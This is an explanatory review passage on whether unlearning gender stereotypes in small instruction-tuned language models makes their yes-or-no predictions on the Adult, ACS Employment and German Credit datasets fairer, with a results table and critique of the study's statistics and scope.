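To find out whether reducing intrinsic bias makes a model fairer in use, researchers have to change the intrinsic bias and then measure the effect on a task. A correlation cannot show this. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini.

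Their method uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training pursues four goals at once:

1. Lower the probability of the stereotypical answer.
2. Raise the probability of the other answer.
3. Reduce the difference between the two probabilities.
4. Keep the model's predictions on neutral prompts close to what they were before.

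The third goal prevents overcorrection. With an older method that lacked this goal, Gemma went from choosing the stereotypical answer 81% of the time to always choosing the anti-stereotypical one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original and treated models to make yes-or-no predictions from descriptions of people, which included their sex. The tasks were predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 (the Adult dataset), has a job (ACS Employment) or is a good credit risk (German Credit). One measure of fairness was demographic parity, the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts "yes". The table gives this difference in percentage points, before and after treatment, next to the intrinsic gap between the two answers:

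| Model | Intrinsic gap | Adult | ACS Employment | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 → 5.9 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.4 → 9.2 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 41.8 → 2.9 | 34.2 → 33.1 | 7.5 → 7.3 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

The intrinsic gap fell by 85% to 93%, but on the two larger datasets no gap in predictions fell by more than about one percentage point. The changes on German Credit were larger and less consistent. For Llama, two of the three fairness measures became much worse, but the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank from 14.6 percentage points to 8.4. Arzaghi and colleagues suggest that the small size of this dataset may explain some of its unusual results.

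On Adult, the task data probably explains why so little changed. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that uses no language model, had a gap of 32.6 points on the same task. The salary data alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the language models', and removing stereotypes learned in pre-training would not change that data.

Of 27 comparisons across three models, three datasets and three fairness measures, 23 improved after treatment, though the size of the changes is less encouraging. Arzaghi and colleagues report statistically significant improvements in demographic parity and equalized odds, which compares error rates for men and women. Their test counts only how many of the nine results on each measure improved, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. It also treats the nine results as independent, although they share models and datasets. The paper at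 one point calls the improvement significant on all three measures, but the p-value for accuracy differences is 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Combining the treatment with changes to the task data sometimes reduced the gap much more than the treatment alone. In one set of tests, the researchers used Llama's internal vectors as input to a logistic regression instead of fine-tuning Llama. The gap on ACS Employment fell from 8.4 points to 7.1 with the intrinsic treatment, to 8.0 with extra training examples in which the person's gender was swapped, and to 1.4 with both. This fits the view of Steed and colleagues that the task data deserves attention, but it also suggests that intrinsic bias can limit the effect of better task data.

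Arzaghi and colleagues found that reducing intrinsic bias was often followed by slightly fairer predictions, but they say that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between the size of intrinsic bias and fairness in use. They compared treated models with untreated ones, so some of the effect could come from the additional training. A third group of models with the same amount of unrelated training would help rule this out.

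### Uses covered by the evidence

For gender bias in causal models, these studies cover three kinds of use: choosing which of two people a pronoun refers to in an English sentence, writing short texts about someone with a given occupation, and making yes-or-no predictions from tables of personal data. Besides the pronoun task, Sivakumar and colleagues tested question answering, but for characteristics such as age and religion, not gender. Lum and colleagues chose the writing tasks from media accounts of how people use language models, and caution that they have not validated the tasks as realistic.

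Debiasing research still relies partly on older models. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) includes Llama 3.2 1B but lists only BERT and GPT-2 as undergoing all its intrinsic, extrinsic and task tests.

Arzaghi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to ranking, recommendation or text generation. A system that ranks job applicants or advises a patient over a long conversation would therefore need its own test. None of these experiments measured effects on people, such as whether a child who hears stereotyped stories rules out certain jobs. Lum and colleagues call for studies of such effects with human participants.
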